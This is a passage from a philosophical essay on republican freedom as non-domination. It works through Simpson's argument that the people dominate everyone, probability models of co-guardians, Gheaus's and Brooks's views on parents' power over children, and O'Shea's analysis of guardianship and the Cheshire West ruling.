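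Hobbes thought people under this arrangement were no less free than the citizens of a republic. He noted that Lucca had *Libertas* written on its towers, but denied that its citizens had more liberty from the state's demands than people in Constantinople under the sultan. By Hobbes's rule, Ruth would owe Daniel obedience as long as he kept thieves away from her savings, and could look for another protector once he failed. Republicans object that this gives her no control over him while he does the job well.

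### Simpson's argument

Pettit hopes to end Hobbes's regress with the people, who control the state and have nobody above them. Simpson argues that this only moves the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You are free only if every power to interfere with you is under external control.
2. The state has such a power, and only the people, acting together, can control it.
3. People who can act together against a state can also act together against any one person.
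4. Nothing outside the people controls how they use that ability.
5. Therefore either the state dominates you or the people do.

He supports the third premise with smaller groups, such as three masters who can interfere with their slave only if two of them agree. If all three are benevolent, two would have to change their minds to endanger the slave, rather than one, but he still has reason to flatter them, and only their good will restrains them. Republicans call the slave of a single kind master unfree for the same reasons.

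The Dalit at the village well is a more realistic case. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could deal with one attacker, but not with an angry Brahmin who persuaded a bystander to help. Even after every villager has rejected caste, they could change their minds and combine against him. Hobbes noticed that the weakest person can kill the strongest by joining with others. So Simpson concludes that kings and generals are no freer than the Dalit, and that nobody who lives among other people can have republican freedom.

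### Whether domination needs a single dominator

One reply is that domination holds only between two agents, each with a will of its own. Simpson takes a test for this from Kolodny, who suggested it on the republicans' behalf without endorsing it. Someone has power over you if he would succeed in interfering with you if he wanted to, with everyone else's will held fixed. If other people's wills were not held fixed, the police could never protect anyone from a burglar's power, because any burglar could get in if the police decided to let him.

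In the case of the three masters, the test implies that the hostile master has no power over the slave, because the other two refuse to help. Each kind master does have power, because she could interfere by joining the hostile one. When all three are kind, none of them could interfere without persuading another, so nobody dominates the slave. By the same test, the Dalit is free once the whole village has rejected caste.

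Simpson replies that the test misses powers that people have only as a group. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to form a chain and rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. They have this power even before they link arms. Similarly, no single person can carry out a revolution. If only individuals and organized bodies could have powers, the people would have no power to restrain the state, and Pettit's division of labour would fail.

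He therefore adds a second test, which is whether the members of a group would succeed if they all wanted to interfere by acting together. By this test, the people could restrain a state, and the three kind masters could harm their slave.

A republican could accept this and stipulate that such powers don't dominate anyone, but it is hard to see why being at the mercy of a mob should be better than being at the mercy of one man. A mob may be less likely to form, but republicans hold that a kind master still dominates, even if he is unlikely to interfere. Belonging to the group doesn't help much either, because someone may have an equal say in what his gang does and still be unable to stop the others from turning on him.

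Simpson also considers whether social disapproval could protect people without depending on anyone's decisions. He answers that disapproval alone does not stop enough thieves or murderers, so somebody has to back it with penalties, and everyone then depends on whoever does so. He allows that machines might one day provide protection that does not depend on anyone's will.

Simpson is right that groups can have powers their members lack. But in his second test, he assumes that the members are already trying to act together, and getting them to try is often the hardest part.

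### What a group needs before it can act

Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Suppose two of them would each like to attack her and would welcome help. They still cannot do it unless each knows what the other wants and they can agree on a time and place. Finding a partner is risky, since in a healthy society the first person to suggest an attack is likely to end up isolated.

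Lovett and Pettit conclude that a group can dominate someone only if it is a "capable team". Its members need not want to interfere, but if they came to want to, each would know that the others did too, and they would have a way to do it. The racists in Pettit's café are a capable team, while a random pair of the jogger's neighbours is not. Simpson has not said enough about the three masters for us to know whether they are one.

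Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to argue that a group has no ability to interfere when each member expects the others not to act, however badly they all want to. Suppose two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both take part. Each loses 1 by taking part and gains 5 if they succeed. If both take part, each is better off by 4. If only one does, he loses 1 and achieves nothing. Each does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to act and also for neither to act. If each expects the other to stay at home, neither will act even if success is worth 500 instead of 5.

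They add that being able to interfere with someone is not domination if people can safely ignore the chance that anyone will use that ability. Their test is whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that nobody would use it. For example, a wife may be certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her from working. Employers may not be certain, so they don't try to recruit her, and she has less reason to train for a career. He still dominates her, because she and the employers would behave differently if it were common knowledge that he would never use this power. By contrast, flatmates could keep each other indoors if they were willing to go to prison for it, but neither dominates the other, because common knowledge that neither would do this wouldn't change how they behave.

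Lovett and Pettit use these conditions to reject Simpson's third premise. If a government cancelled an election, protesters in a healthy democracy could expect others to back them, and civic groups would know how to organize. Nobody has a similar plan for ganging up on Ruth, and the people who would defend the constitution would probably condemn anyone who proposed one. Pettit now describes the people as a team with a limited set of plans. He compares them to drivers, who can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no common plan for attacking cyclists.

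This is a good answer to the claim that everyone is at the mercy of every possible mob, but it is less reassuring for unpopular minorities. In *Domination and Enforcement*, Daniel Guillery doubts that people can be ready to resist only in good causes, because they have to judge what counts as an abuse. If most of them came to believe that protecting the republic required action against some minority, they could use the same networks and count on the same support. An institution with the power to stop them would also need someone to control it.

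Kolodny argues that the people can also interfere with an individual by doing nothing, since they need only stop restraining the state and let it interfere. Pettit calls this a bad argument because having a plan for checking the state does not give people a plan for ceasing to check it, just as knowing the rules of the road does not give drivers a plan for abandoning them together.

People can fail to protect a group without planning to. If the government closed the bank accounts of an unpopular group and everyone else decided that it was none of their business, the government would succeed. Pettit could say that the other citizens would not be dominating the victims, since nobody would be directing their inaction, but nothing would stop the state from dominating the group. Guillery points out that an individual can force the state to take notice of her only with the help of many other citizens.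 Lovett and Pettit accept that an intimidated or apathetic people may be unable to restrain a government.

So Simpson has not shown that everyone is always dominated. But he is right that people's protection against the state depends on others being willing to help, and no external check can guarantee that they will.

Guillery suggests that republicans could also object only to *unequal* domination. If all citizens were equally exposed to others combining against them, nobody would be anyone's inferior. This would answer Simpson's claim that republican freedom is impossible, but it would leave people as insecure as Schmidt's gunfighters. It also wouldn't help a minority that the majority can always outnumber, or someone under a guardian.

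### Three co-guardians

The difficulty of getting together protects the jogger from her neighbours, but it does not protect Ruth from a committee. Suppose Daniel, Helen and Ruth's solicitor become her co-guardians. Any two of them can block her payments, and she can no longer dismiss them. Each has a 1% chance of turning hostile in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are hostile in the same year is

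3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. With Daniel alone, it would be 1%, so the committee makes Ruth more than thirty times safer.

Over ten years, her risk is about 0.3%, compared with 9.6% under Daniel alone. But the 0.3% figure assumes that a guardian who turns hostile recovers or leaves by the end of the year. If hostile guardians stay hostile and nobody replaces them, the ten-year risk is 2.6%, because a guardian who turns hostile in the second year can wait for another to turn in the eighth.

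The guardians may also all turn hostile for the same reason. All three might need money after investing in the same failing company, or believe a rumour that Ruth has lost her mind. In the table, each guardian's yearly risk of turning hostile is still 1%, but in some years a shared cause turns all three at once.

| Guardians | Chance of a shared cause in a year | Chance in a year that enough turn hostile to act |
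|---|---|---|
| Daniel alone | – | 1% |
| Three, fully independent | 0 | 0.03% |
| Three, slightly connected | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Three, strongly connected | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Three who always turn together | 1% | 1% |

A shared cause that occurs once in a thousand years is enough to quadruple the risk. Three brothers who all expect to inherit might be hardly any safer than one.

Even guardians with separate motives can influence one another. The chance that at least one of the three turns hostile in a given year is almost 3%, three times the risk with Daniel alone. If a lone hostile guardian can persuade one of the others to join him one time in ten, Ruth's yearly risk rises from 0.03% to about 0.32%. If he succeeds one time in three, the committee is no safer than Daniel alone.

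None of these figures changes Simpson's verdict. He would say that the co-guardians dominate Ruth even if all three are kind and fully independent, because two of them could combine against her. By Kolodny's test, none of them would dominate her, because none could act without changing another's mind.

Simpson has the stronger argument here, even if we accept Lovett and Pettit's conditions. Ruth's co-guardians know one another, and the bank will act on any two signatures, so any two who wanted to block a payment could arrange it with one phone call. Lovett and Pettit allow that a slave may have good reason to fear three masters who are not yet a capable team but could easily become one. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire a power over him, but Ruth's co-guardians already have such a power over her.

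Guillery makes a similar point about constitutions that divide power among many officials. Dividing power makes the state less likely to form a hostile will, but doesn't stop it from acting on one if enough officials agree. For Ruth, adding independent guardians is a very good way to reduce the risk of abuse. To end the committee's domination, she would also need some control over it, such as the right to dismiss its members.

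### Civic virtue

Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring an external check on every power to interfere and return to the older republican idea that freedom depends on civic virtue. In its full form, civic virtue includes fair-minded participation by citizens and dedicated service by leaders. At a minimum, it means enough sympathy or moral commitment to resist the temptation to gang up on other people.

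Simpson quotes Skinner's contrast between two traditions in political thought. David Hume and others thought governments work well when their institutions are strong, while Machiavelli and Montesquieu thought even the best institutions could not restrain corrupt people. Republicans have usually sided with Machiavelli, but Simpson argues that Pettit's requirement puts him on Hume's side, because it does not allow anyone's freedom to depend on other people's virtue.

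Lovett and Pettit agree that self-restraint does not remove domination, but their reply to Simpson relies on good character more than they acknowledge. The jogger is safe partly because anyone looking for an accomplice to attack the jogger would disgust the neighbours. That disgust is an external check on the would-be attacker, but it exists only because the neighbours are decent people. Each neighbour may also worry about what the others would think, but that worry would disappear too if most of them came to approve of attacking joggers.

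If Ruth's freedom ultimately depends on the decency of her fellow citizens, republicans have to explain why it is worse for her to depend on one protector, Daniel, than on many citizens. In that case, they cannot answer that free people never depend on anyone's good will.

One reason is that a great many citizens would have to change before Ruth lost their protection, whereas Daniel is one man. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a war or a scare can change many minds at once, just as shared causes can affect all the co-guardians. A better reason is that Daniel faces more temptation. He can use his power every day, over money he may inherit. A juror or a protester has to do the right thing only now and then, and usually gains little by doing wrong.

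Both reasons concern how likely Ruth is to be harmed, which republicans wanted to keep separate from whether she is free. Republicans can add that citizens depend on one another, while Ruth depends on Daniel and he does not depend on her. This is a difference in standing as well as in risk, though it may not reassure a permanent minority much.

The case for a virtuous protector is therefore somewhat stronger than Pettit allows, because any free society has to rely partly on good character. But it has to rely on the character of the people as a whole because nobody is left to check them. Other people can still check Daniel, so his good character is no reason to leave him unchecked. The same applies to experts who want to rule because they are wise and well-meaning.

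Checking him takes some virtue too, because the bank can require Helen's signature before it blocks a payment but cannot make her think about what she is signing.

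## Protecting children, who cannot yet control their protectors

Suppose Daniel also has a four-year-old daughter, Ella. He decides where she lives, what she eats and which doctor she sees. Ruth can dismiss Daniel with a letter, but Ella is too young to write one, and even if she could, she would still need somebody to look after her.

Monarchists once traced all political authority to fathers' power over their children. The royalist Robert Filmer, in *Patriarcha* (1680), called the subjection of children "the fountain of all regal authority". He believed that God had made Adam lord of his descendants, that the patriarchs had inherited this lordship, including the power of life and death, and that every king is the heir of those first fathers or should count as one. On this view, even a boy who inherits a crown has a father's right over elderly subjects. Filmer thought a king's rights differed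 from a father's only in how many people they covered.

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), accepted that parents rule their children but denied that this showed anything about the power of kings. He argued that parents have this power only because they have a duty to look after their children until the children can reason for themselves. A father who abandons his child has no power over it, and a foster father who takes it in has as much as any natural father. The power never extends to the child's life or property. Locke compared it to swaddling clothes because it supports children while they are weak and falls away as they grow up.

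Locke thought that political power differed from parental power in its source and purpose. Parents have their power by nature, for the benefit of children who cannot yet manage their own affairs, while governors get theirs by agreement from people who can. He also pointed out that a subject with children has as much parental power over them as the king has over his own, which would be impossible if all parental power belonged to the king. Even Adam's rightful heir would have to obey his mother and his nurse if he came to the throne as a baby.

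So a ruler who calls himself the father of his people would have to justify his authority by showing that they cannot reason, rather than that he loves them. His authority would end once they could reason.

Locke had much less to say about who would stop a bad parent. He saw little danger that parents would be too harsh, because he thought God had given them tenderness for their children. Republicans do not accept a master's kindness as a sufficient safeguard against abuse of his power, and it is not obvious why they should accept a parent's tenderness as one.

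### What a child's interests require

Gheaus (2021) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that republicans should find ordinary parenthood troubling. Children do not choose their parents and cannot leave them, and parents have power over almost every part of their children's lives. In *Having slaves and raising children*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Gheaus compares custody with slaveholding because the law in both cases gives people more control over others than they can justify. But while a master persuaded by Pettit can free his slaves, a parent who handed a child over to the state would probably leave the child worse off.

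To define what counts as checking a parent, Gheaus returns to the substantive account, on which one person dominates another if he can set back her interests with impunity. She does so because Pettit's democratic account would require young children to control their parents, which they have neither the ability nor the moral authority to do, and Lovett's procedural account would require a baby to know the rules.

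That account was risky for Ruth, but it suits Ella better, because adults are right to overrule a four-year-old who wants a fifth ice cream or refuses to go to school. In a later handbook chapter, *Republican Families?*, Gheaus adds that a child's own view of her interests should replace the adults' view in each area where she becomes competent. For example, Ella might choose her jumper at four and her friends at fourteen.

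Some of the interests Gheaus describes concern well-being, such as food, safety, health care, education and close relationships. Children have a right to an adequate level of these, though not to the highest level. Others concern respect. Ella has an interest in getting what she needs to become autonomous, and in making the decisions she is already mature enough to make. The philosopher Matthew Clayton would add an interest in not being used to express her parents' values, for instance by being enrolled in their religion. In 2021 Gheaus leaves open whether children have this interest, but in the later chapter she treats such enrolment as domination.

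Gheaus asks whether Ella's interests justify each part of Daniel's power, and whether they justify giving that power to him. It isn't enough that Ella is better off with him than with nobody, because almost any parent could meet that standard, including a Roman father with the legal power to kill his children.

She thinks the present rules fail on both counts. Adoptive parents have to pass tests, but biological parents get custody automatically and usually lose it only if somebody detects abuse or serious neglect. Many countries let parents refuse vaccines that would benefit a child, or circumcise a son to preserve their culture. Parents can also dismiss a nanny who has looked after a child for years and forbid the two to meet again. They do not have to show that any of this is good for the child.

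Many liberals would also restrict these powers, but they usually give some weight to adults' interest in being parents. Gheaus gives that interest no weight in deciding who gets custody. We do not accept one person's fulfillment as a justification for holding power over another adult without consent, and she sees no reason to treat children differently.

Taken literally, her principle would give every child to whoever would raise it best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* describes the usual objections to such views. An aunt might have a claim to a child whose parents were adequate, and the state might have to take newborns from poor parents and give them to richer ones.

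Gheaus replies that moving a child would often destroy a relationship the child needs, so custody would rarely change. She also doubts that anyone could design a reliable test, because experts keep changing their minds about good parenting. These are good reasons to leave Ella where she is. They are weaker for a newborn, who has had little time to form attachments, though Gheaus thinks even a newborn may have a valuable relationship with its birth mother. She admits she does not know whether the case against licensing parents is conclusive.

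### Why some domination stays

Even if the law took away every power that Ella's interests do not justify, Daniel would still make hundreds of small decisions for her each week, often without time to think. He would sometimes choose a walk he enjoys over a game that would do her more good. Gheaus does not object to that, because people who share their lives have to take turns, and a young child cannot agree to a compromise. If closeness with Daniel is worth more to Ella than the game, the walk may not be against her interests overall.

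But closeness also requires freedom from constant monitoring, which republicans find harder to accept. An inspector could prevent many abuses by watching Daniel and Ella all day, but they could not have a close relationship while he watched, or if Daniel constantly monitored himself. Without the inspector, Daniel will sometimes be able to act against Ella's interests and get away with it. In the later chapter, Gheaus adds that intimacy may consist partly in this sort of vulnerability, since Ella could hardly be close to Daniel if he had no power to hurt her feelings.

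Gheaus concludes that it is in children's interests to have parents who dominate them a little, but not parents who misuse that power. The remaining domination is regrettable but justified, and we should minimize it. Only someone who treats non-domination as one good among others can accept this conclusion. If domination without consent were always forbidden, we would have to give up intimate child-rearing, and she rightly finds it hard to believe that we should.

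She also thinks that republicans should give up some of a child's well-being to reduce domination, provided that the child still gets adequate care. That is more doubtful for a baby, who cannot resent living by someone's permission as Ruth can resent living by Daniel's, even if he never refuses it. It is hard to say what a baby gains from limiting power that no one uses over her if this makes her life slightly worse. The trade makes more sense for a fourteen-year-old, who has plans that her parents could veto.

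### Several carers

Gheaus's main remedy is to break up what she calls the monopoly of care. Gheaus, in *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children* (2018), takes the argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thought that dependency creates an unacceptable risk of abuse when four conditions hold together:

1. One party has much more power than the other.
2. The weaker party has a vital need for something.
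3. The stronger party has discretion over whether to provide it.
4. The weaker party cannot get it anywhere else.

A child will always need care, and a carer needs enough power to put a protesting toddler to bed. Carers also need some discretion, unless children are to be raised by robots that follow rules. That leaves only the last condition to remove. Gheaus thinks that having two parents who live together does not remove it, because their interests are so closely tied that they may cover up each other's failings.

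At a minimum, Gheaus would stop parents from ending a relationship that benefits the child. Suppose Ruth looks after Ella every Thursday. At present, Ella's father, Daniel, can end this because Ruth has annoyed him, so Ruth has to stay on good terms with him to keep seeing Ella. Under this rule, he would need a reason that concerned Ella's good. A school-age child could choose to visit a museum with her teacher on a Sunday morning instead of playing sports with her parents, and a teenager who had fallen out with her parents could stay with another trusted adult.

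Some children have no one like Ruth, so Gheaus would also give each child a secular godparent, who lives elsewhere but has a right and a duty to stay in the child's life. Every child would also, or instead, attend good day care, which the 2018 paper proposes making compulsory after the age of one. Staff would have to stay long enough for the children to know them. The state would need to check only that these adults were unlikely to do harm, which is easier than finding the best parent for each child.

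Unlike a co-guardian of Ruth's account, a carer left alone with a child can hurt the child without anyone else's agreement. Suppose that each carer has a 1% chance of being someone who would mistreat a baby from the start. If a baby has one carer and nobody else sees her until she starts school at four, she can expect 0.01 × 48 months of mistreatment, or about half a month. With four carers, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to almost 4%. But if each of the others has an even chance every month of noticing and stopping the mistreatment, it lasts little more than a month on average, and the expected total falls to about a tenth of what it was with one carer.

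On these assumptions, the benefit disappears if each adult's monthly chance of noticing is below about 3%, so a godparent who visits only at Christmas, or a nursery that changes its staff every term, could make things worse.

Gheaus cites research finding that good day care benefits children over the age of one, and that a single dependable adult can help a child become resilient. She also cites evidence that children are safer on average in formal child care than at home. This difference may be due as much to the setting as to the people, since nursery staff usually work in front of one another. The evidence therefore supports letting other adults see a child regularly more than it supports godparents who would be alone with the child.

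Parents might object that they know which adults are bad for their child. Gheaus answers that most of the people they would exclude are allowed to raise children of their own, so society evidently does not consider them harmful. But a neighbour could be a decent father to his own sons and still make Ella miserable by laughing at her stammer. Daniel should be able to keep him away at once and justify it afterwards, because a mistaken ban that lasts a week usually does less harm than a cruel companion.

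Gheaus is more convincing about the burden on adults. Families might find it harder to move to another city, and some people might decide not to have children. She replies that bans on child labour and on hitting children may also have put some people off parenthood, and that nobody thinks this counted against the bans.

Several carers would also reduce parents' control over what a child comes to believe. Clayton thinks that parents should not steer their children towards a religion or a contested way of life, whatever their reasons for believing in it. He allows a parent to serve meat for a balanced diet, but not to raise a meat-eater. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, allows parents to argue for their own values if they are truthful, encourage the child to reflect, make no threats, and make sure that she meets influences they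 do not control. The last condition fits the republican worry better than Clayton's rule does, because outsiders can see whether Ella meets people who disagree with Daniel, but can only guess why he serves her meat.

### Whether parents dominate at all

Brooks (2024), in *Republican Children*, thinks Gheaus concedes too much. If domination is an evil that everyone should be spared, republicans cannot make an exception for children. He argues that they do not need one, because parents who stay within limits that citizens control do not dominate their children.

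He compares parents to police officers. An officer can choose whether to search a suspect, and two officers may choose differently, but neither dominates anyone if both follow rules that the public can debate and change. Similarly, parents may choose whether to raise a child as a vegetarian, but they may not starve her. Their discretion is legitimate because other people have set its limits and those limits serve the child.

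As a child, Ella has no part in deciding what parents may do. Brooks answers that few citizens take part in every decision that binds them, and that many lack the expertise to do so. He admits that leaving out a whole class of people is more serious, but points out that children are left out only for a time. Ella can help to make these decisions when she grows up.

Brooks is right that discretion alone is not domination. Daniel does not dominate Ella merely because no law tells him what to cook. But a later vote does little for her now. If a country denied the vote to everyone under forty, a thirty-year-old would not be free just because he would eventually turn forty. The difference must be that Ella cannot yet use a vote. This explains why other people should control Daniel on her behalf, but it does not give her any control over him.

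The voters who set the limits also have their own interests, since many are parents who may want wide powers over their children. If they voted to let parents refuse a useful vaccine, Brooks would have to say either that the vote made the refusal legitimate or that the limits must serve children whatever the voters think. He seems to favor the second answer, since he keeps returning to the child's best interests. That brings him close to Gheaus's account, with public control as a way of enforcing it.

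The police comparison also holds only if somebody can find out what happened. A suspect can complain about an unlawful search and produce witnesses, but Ella may not know that anything is wrong, and most of what happens to her is at home. If nobody can enforce limits on Daniel there, they don't reduce his power in practice.

### Watching the family

Enforcing the limits more strictly would give the state more power. An official who could enter Daniel's home at any time and remove Ella would have power over both of them. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, liberal critics whom Brooks discusses, warn that a republican government "will be big government", because republicans object to interference only when it is arbitrary. Brennan and Lomasky would rather protect people by helping them leave, as a worker can leave a bad employer. They were not writing about children, who cannot leave home and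 find another family by themselves.

Gheaus's remedies are partly meant to avoid this problem. A teacher or godparent who already knows Ella can notice that something is wrong without inspecting her home, and Gheaus argues that this is less intrusive than sending social workers to every family. But her scheme would move some power from parents to officials as well as to other carers, because the state would have to license the godparents, compel attendance at day care and settle disputes about who may see the child.

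The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé thinks that family and state should limit each other, since a child would be in danger under the absolute authority of either. Gheaus agrees but says that the two must also be independent of each other. At the moment, a parent who dislikes a teacher's questions can often move the child to another school. A single state agency would also have a monopoly if it ran the nurseries, chose the godparents and decided when to remove a child.

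A court could hear disputes only when somebody complained, and Ella could have a lawyer independent of both Daniel and the agency. Daniel could then contest an order to remove Ella, and Ruth could contest his decision to keep her and Ella apart. Ella would still depend on adults to speak for her, but no single adult or agency could silence all the others. The court will not learn of everything that happens at home, since that would require the constant inspection that Gheaus rejects for the child's own sake.

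### The critique from dependency

Some feminist philosophers think republicans have made a deeper mistake. Everyone begins life in someone else's care, and a theory that treats this as a kind of slavery may rest on the wrong idea of domination. Marilyn Friedman, whom Gheaus quotes, argues that the capacity to interfere with someone arbitrarily is often the same capacity that a carer uses to help. Nobody can list in advance what a sick or frightened child will need, so a carer must have discretion in how to respond. If this discretion is enough for domination, all good carers dominate the children they look after, which is why Friedman and Eva Kittay reserve the word "domination" for power that someone abuses or tries to abuse.

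Costa's reply about a woman who avoids interference by ingratiating herself also applies to children. Suppose Daniel had a violent temper, and Ella had learned to be so quiet and charming that he never lost his temper with her. If he did not mean to frighten her, Friedman and Kittay would have trouble explaining what was wrong. Ella has a complaint about Daniel's power over her itself, and she had that complaint before she learned to manage him.

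Republicans can also answer that carers need discretion but seldom need impunity. A surgeon must be free to decide what to do when a patient starts bleeding, but she can still be held accountable for her decision the next day. Daniel needs to be able to carry Ella out of a shop without asking anyone, but he does not need the power to break her arm without being punished. Pettit thinks a culture of children's rights and proper guards against abuse can keep parents from dominating their children, and those guards leave a parent free to make most everyday decisions.

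This answer covers the serious harms, but not the cold silence at dinner or the favourite story that Daniel refuses to read because he is cross. No court should hear such cases, so he can do these things without being punished. Gheaus accepts that this is domination, and that adults who love each other have a similar power over each other. Adults can usually leave, though they lose something by leaving, so their position is less troubling than a child's.

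One could instead raise the threshold for domination, as Pettit does for adults when he sets trivial choices aside. Then an affectionate father who is sometimes unfair would not dominate his daughter. That seems closer to how people use the word, and it avoids describing every close friendship as mutual domination. But small powers add up, as they did for the psychiatric inpatient. A father who belittled his daughter every evening might never do anything a court could punish, and she would still grow up afraid of him.

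Friedman and Kittay are therefore right that republicans cannot aim to remove all unchecked power from care, but this does not show that the republican definition of domination is wrong. If unchecked power counted as domination only once a parent abused it, there would be no grounds for objecting to a father's legal right to sell his children until he used it.

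## Guardianship of adults judged unable to decide

Ella will outgrow Daniel's authority, but Ruth may come to need more of it. Suppose she develops dementia. Some mornings she writes to the bank to dismiss Daniel, and by the afternoon she asks him why he hasn't paid her bills. She can no longer reliably use the checks she set up on his power, so Daniel asks a court to make him her guardian.

### How guardianship works

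Procedures vary, but a case usually begins when a relative, doctor or social worker asks a court to find that someone cannot make certain decisions. The judge hears medical evidence and should also hear from the person or a lawyer acting for her. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) sets out a test that is materially the same in Northern Ireland, England and Wales. The judge asks whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If she cannot, the judge asks whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause.

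The test applies to particular decisions. Ruth might be able to say where she wants to live but unable to keep track of the sale of her house from one day to the next. English law also forbids treating her as incapable merely because she chooses unwisely, so wanting to invest in the restaurant would not be enough to show that she is incapable. Older guardianship laws, some still in force, let a judge declare someone incapable in general, so a man who could not manage his investments might also lose the right to marry or vote.

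Next the judge appoints a guardian, usually a relative, but a professional or public official if no relative is suitable. The guardian may control the ward's property, her personal affairs (such as housing and medical care), or both. English judges are supposed to grant powers as narrow and brief as practicable, and can make a single decision themselves instead of appointing anyone.

In England, Daniel would have to act in Ruth's *best interests*. He would have to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult people close to her where practicable, but he would not have to do what she wanted or what they advised. Some American states instead use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the ward would have made. Suppose Ruth has sent her friend Miriam 100 a month for years. Daniel would probably continue the payments under substituted judgment,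 but under best interests he could decide that Ruth now needs the money for her own care.

Guardians commonly have to file accounts with a court or public office. Ruth can ask a judge to restore her rights if she recovers or proves able to manage with help. But she may need a lawyer and a doctor's report, and her guardian, Daniel, controls the money to pay for them. The court can check Daniel's conduct, but it depends on other people to report problems.

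### O'Shea's republican analysis

On Lovett's account, power stops dominating once known rules reliably constrain it. O'Shea's *Disability and Domination* gives two reasons to doubt that these laws prevent domination, even by that standard. The first is that mental health and capacity laws mostly create powers, not duties. A doctor who may detain a patient may also decide not to, so the patient depends on the doctor's forbearance and has reason to stay on good terms with him.

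The second reason is that the legal tests are vague. O'Shea quotes the legal scholar Genevra Richardson on the "considerable flexibility" that lets courts reach the outcome they prefer. He also cites research in which judges disagreed substantially about how dangerous a patient must be before a court should order hospital treatment.

A vague test can still produce consistent results. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients using a structured questionnaire. Their agreement score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the interviewers were researchers with nothing at stake in the answer, whereas a doctor whose patient refuses treatment has a reason to look harder for signs of incapacity.

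Courts are unlikely to hear about the small decisions that add up to what O'Shea calls micro-domination. Darby Penney, a former psychiatric patient whom he quotes, felt the lack of choice most in these routine matters. In a review of interviews with people with intellectual disabilities, some residents described being at the mercy of staff moods. If a judge limited Daniel's guardianship of Ruth to her money, he could not choose where she lives, but the staff at her home would still decide when she could use the phone.

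O'Shea defends applying a theory of political freedom even to mealtimes, because life in an institution can become so restricted that small decisions matter a great deal. Someone who leaves the building once a week has more at stake in that outing than most people have in any one of theirs.

He then answers three objections. The first is that people who cannot decide cannot be dominated, because Pettit defines domination in terms of choices that the other person could otherwise make, and Ruth can no longer make many of hers. O'Shea replies that a person can make a choice without making it competently. A woman with dementia who heads for the front door has chosen to go out, even if she does not understand the danger from traffic. Staff may be right to stop her, but they are still overriding a choice. O'Shea leaves open whether the few people who are too disabled to choose anything can be dominated.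 Gheaus's account of children would cover them, because it depends on people's interests rather than their choices.

The second objection is that liberals can explain the same harm without mentioning domination. Kramer's answer about flattery also covers a resident who has to be deferential to staff. O'Shea imagines a care worker who would never interfere, however rude the resident was. The resident keeps all her options but may not know it, so she may still be afraid. She also needs the care worker's permission for things the care worker can do without asking anyone. A liberal could call the fear a harm without calling it unfreedom, so the point about permission is the better reply.

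The third objection, from Friedman, is that republicans undervalue dependence on carers. O'Shea answers that reducing a carer's power can reduce welfare too much, and that republicans can accept this because they need not rank non-domination above all other values.

### Why a right to complain may not be enough

Republican theorists usually want people to be able to contest the power others have over them, and O'Shea thinks this could improve care. In one of his examples, a woman with early-onset dementia walked out of her nursing home and was nearly hit by a car. He would want publicly known rules, which people with dementia had helped to shape, to be in place before the staff stopped her from going out again. He also thinks the staff should encourage her to give her view and let her start a review inside the home, and that a judge should consider the restriction because it is so serious.

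But people use a complaints procedure only if they think their complaint is worth making. Judi Chamberlin, a former psychiatric patient, recalled learning in hospital that her "thoughts, feelings, and opinions counted for little". O'Shea also cites the US National Council on Disability, which found that many psychiatric patients stop protesting after years of having their wishes ignored.

O'Shea thinks Pettit's version of contestation can make this worse. Pettit would send many disputes to tribunals and professional bodies, away from public pressure. O'Shea argues that if experts always act for people with disabilities, those people lose the skills and confidence to act for themselves. He would give organizations of disabled people real power over policy and the review of individual complaints.

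This would probably give Ruth's care home better rules, but it may not give Ruth more control. People well enough to sit on a panel may have little in common with residents too ill to attend, and a former patient who overrules Daniel is still deciding for Ruth. O'Shea's remedy works best for people who could recover their ability to object.

### Confinement in a kind home

People who will never complain need a check that doesn't depend on a complaint. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights can provide one. If the state is responsible for depriving someone of liberty, it must follow a legal procedure, and the person must be able to have a court review the detention. In English hospitals and care homes, the procedure is the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, under which the local authority arranges independent assessments. Whether Ruth gets these assessments depends on what counts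 as a deprivation of liberty.

The UK Supreme Court gave a broad answer in 2014, in a case about three people who nobody claimed were badly treated. *P v Cheshire West & Chester Council & another* (2014), a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes them. P, a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed bungalow and went out often with a carer. MIG, a young woman with a learning disability, lived with a foster mother to whom she was devoted. She never tried to leave alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. Her sister MEG lived in a residential home, where staff sometimes restrained her physically and gave her tranquillizers.

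The Court of Appeal had found no deprivation of liberty in any of the three cases. It had compared P with other people who had his disabilities and would need similar supervision anywhere. The Supreme Court reversed this, unanimously for P and by four to three for the sisters. Lady Hale held that liberty must mean the same for everyone, disabled or not. Her "acid test" was whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. The test applied even if the home was pleasant, the carers meant well and nobody objected.

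O'Shea quotes another of the judges, Lord Kerr, as a typical believer in freedom as the absence of constraint. The ruling still fits the republican view well, especially in MIG's case. Her foster mother had never had to stop her from leaving, but the majority took into account that she would have done so if MIG had tried. They held that someone independent must check periodically that living with her foster mother was still in MIG's best interests, but they did not order her release.

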